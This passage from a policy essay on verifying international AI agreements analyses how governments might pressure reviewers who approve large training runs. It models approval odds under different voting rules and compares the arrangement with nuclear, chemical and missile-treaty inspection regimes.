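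A government can also put pressure on these companies instead of the reviewer. A company that may lose its main product for 18 days after one letter has a strong reason to please the government, and it could make clear to a former employee on the board that she would not be welcome back. The second premise is therefore true, and more clearly so for AI than for most fields. Protected pay and the right to live elsewhere would reduce this pressure, but nothing in the earlier sections removes all of it.

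### Could the pressure stay hidden?

Pressure that comes through an employer or a secret legal request leaves little evidence. Known cases also give a misleading picture, because they usually came to light when the official refused, and an official who gave in would have had no reason to tell anyone. Mazilu wrote to the UN about the pressure on him, and the Chinese verbatim reporters told a tribunal about the demands that they hand over pay.

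The pessimist's case is weaker here than it would have been for those officials, because rival intelligence agencies would be watching. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence work as one of six ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, and say a state might be able to do it alone. A rival that could intercept a laboratory director's call to a board member would have good reason to do so. Still, an agency rarely wants to reveal how it obtained a recording, and other countries could not easily check that the recording was genuine. A rival that disliked a ruling could also fabricate evidence. Australia's foreign minister warned in November that AI makes foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and more difficult to detect".

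The rival should therefore be able to give its evidence confidentially to the independent judge who receives reports of pressure. The judge would not have to accept the evidence as proof and would only need to call in the reviewer and ask her about it.

Baker and colleagues also recommend interviewing the staff of AI projects, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Interviews would work for reviewers too. If the judge interviewed every member alone before each vote, a frightened reviewer would not have to attract attention by asking for a meeting, and her government would know only that she had been interviewed like everyone else.

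The length of a training run helps as well. According to Belfield, the most capable systems take months to train. A tribunal's judgment usually arrives too late to save an official's job, but evidence of pressure that emerges six weeks after a vote could still stop the run if the approval allows for suspension. The evidence has to emerge before training ends, because a finished model can be copied and hidden. A home government can probably hide its pressure until the vote, but hiding it from a suspicious rival for several more months is much harder.

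### How many reviewers would have to yield?

The nine-member board stands five to four against the request. Suppose that each of the two opponents from the applicant's state independently has a 0.3 probability of switching to a yes under pressure. This probability is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often reviewers give in.

If approval needs five votes, one switch is enough. The chance that neither switches is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the request passes with probability 0.51. If approval needs six votes, both must switch, and the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

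The drop is this large only if the two decide independently. But they face the same government, which might make the same threat to both and learn from one how to pressure the other. If they always yielded or held firm together, the probability would be 0.3 under either rule.

A powerful state can also pressure people who are not its nationals, for instance with sanctions, so the fourth column of the table assumes that each of the other three opponents yields with probability 0.1. The last column shows the drawback of the stricter rules when there is no pressure, assuming a safe run that each reviewer independently recognises as safe with probability 0.8.

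| Approval rule | The two nationals yield independently | They yield together or not at all | Independently, and the other three opponents may yield too | Chance that a free board refuses a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine votes | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Six of nine | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Seven of nine | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Five votes, with the applicant's two nationals barred | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

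The last row assumes that approval still needs five votes. If a majority of the seven remaining members were enough, the government would win by four votes to three without pressing anyone.

Barring nationals still generally makes sense, because they probably support their own state far more often than they oppose it, as did the judges Posner and de Figueiredo studied. If the two nationals had been among the four supporters, barring them would have left two votes against five.

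The board could also choose its members for each case by lot. Suppose it draws nine reviewers from a pool of 40 that includes two nationals of the applicant's state. There is about a 60 per cent chance that neither would sit on the case, and only about a 5 per cent chance that both would. The government could pressure both in advance, but it would usually gain nothing for the risk. If the draw took place a few days before the vote, the government would have little time to pressure the people chosen.

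These rules also change how large a penalty must be to deter a government from applying pressure. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the penalty must exceed 2.55 times the value of the run under the five-vote rule. Under the six-vote rule, 0.45 times is enough if the two reviewers decide independently. No penalty is likely to exceed twice the value of a strategic run, but losing the run and a few later requests might well amount to half that value.

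Some officials do hold out, even against powerful governments. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium were forgeries. The United States was about to invade Iraq, partly on the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Washington later opposed a third term for him, but he got one. However, he had an agency behind him, and the pressure did not come from his own state. A young engineer under pressure from their own government, with parents still living in that country, is in a weaker position.

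The fourth premise is the easiest to make false because the treaty's drafters, though they cannot make a reviewer brave, can decide how many reviewers have to give in before a government gets what it wants.

### Nuclear and chemical inspectors as a comparison

Advocates of an AI agreement often point to the inspectors of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who have worked under independence clauses for decades. Belfield proposes an international AI agency on the IAEA model and argues that AI is in one way easier to monitor, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

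The comparison works well for inspectors who count things. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This closely resembles checking a store of nuclear material. A second inspector can visit, count the same racks and expose a false number.

Reviewers of exemption requests have to predict whether a model that does not exist yet will be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a safety case (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe), but that the field's understanding of AI safety is still underdeveloped. When experts can reasonably disagree, a reviewer who has yielded to pressure from her government can give a respectable technical reason for her vote.

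Nuclear inspectors also rarely decide anything alone. They report their findings, and the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors votes on whether a country has broken its obligations. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only voluntarily, at civilian sites they choose to offer. IAEA inspectors therefore seldom have to rule against the strongest governments on something that matters to them. Making such rulings would be the AI board's main job.

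Chemical weapons inspections are a closer comparison. Inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles, a process that ended in 2023, but both governments had already decided to give up these weapons. The 1998 American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Any member state can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

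Governments might also use an international review to gather intelligence. The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new one, whose staff had to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter.

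In that case a government wanted information from the inspections more than it wanted a particular finding. The same would often be true for AI. A government might not care how its national voted on a foreign run if she could tell it how the run worked. The suspicion that reviewers pass on such information gives other states a reason to withhold files, which makes it harder for honest reviewers to do their job. Reviewers should therefore read a developer's files only on the board's computers, in a room where they cannot copy anything.

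### Inspectors who openly represent their states

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties by giving American and Chinese national inspectors a veto over the smaller runs that need approval. These inspectors openly take orders from their governments, so there is no secret pressure to detect. An American inspector's approval of an American run gives no assurance by itself, but the Chinese inspector must also approve the run and has a strong incentive to look for problems.

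National inspectors have a good record in some arms control treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet teams inspected each other's bases and factories for 13 years. But they checked whether missiles were present or had been destroyed. They could not forbid the other side's next project, and they did not have to agree on anything as uncertain as whether a future AI model would be safe.

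Where national representatives had to agree on disputed findings, deadlock was common. The commission that supervised the 1973 ceasefire in Vietnam had members from Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland, and its reports had to be unanimous. The communist members and the others often disagreed about who had broken the ceasefire, and even about what to investigate. Canada left after about six months.

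A deadlocked exemption request is refused, which is the right result if the run is dangerous. But a rival loses nothing by refusing a safe run unless the other side retaliates. If two states always refused each other's requests, the exemption system would soon become a complete ban, and both would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

The two states could also trade approvals, with the United States approving a risky Chinese run in return for Chinese approval of a risky American one. Each would know what it was getting, and neither would have broken any rule. Other countries would share the risk without having a vote. If other states later joined the agreement's council and got their own inspectors with vetoes, such deals would be harder to make, but deadlock would be more likely.

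An agreement could use both designs and require a run to win five votes on the board and the consent of each national inspector. Pressure on the board would then achieve much less. If the rival's inspector consents to only one in five disputed runs, the chance that the pressed board's approval takes effect falls from 0.51 to about 0.10. A deal between the two states would no longer be enough to clear a run either, because five independent reviewers would also have to approve it.

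The combination is still vulnerable if the two states make a deal and both press their nationals. If one of the other three opponents is a citizen of the rival state and now also yields with probability 0.3, the request passes with probability 0.66 under the five-vote rule and 0.22 under the six-vote rule. Reviewers from third countries are therefore especially valuable on a request that both Washington and Beijing support, and the board should have enough of them to refuse it without American or Chinese votes.

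This extra safety would block some harmless projects. On the assumptions in the table, a free board that needs five votes would approve about 98 per cent of safe runs. If the rival's inspector refused half of those, only 49 per cent would go ahead. Inspectors should therefore have to give written reasons for a refusal, and the board should publish its own assessment beside them. A government could still block a cancer model to slow down its rival, but its inspector's stated reasons would be public.
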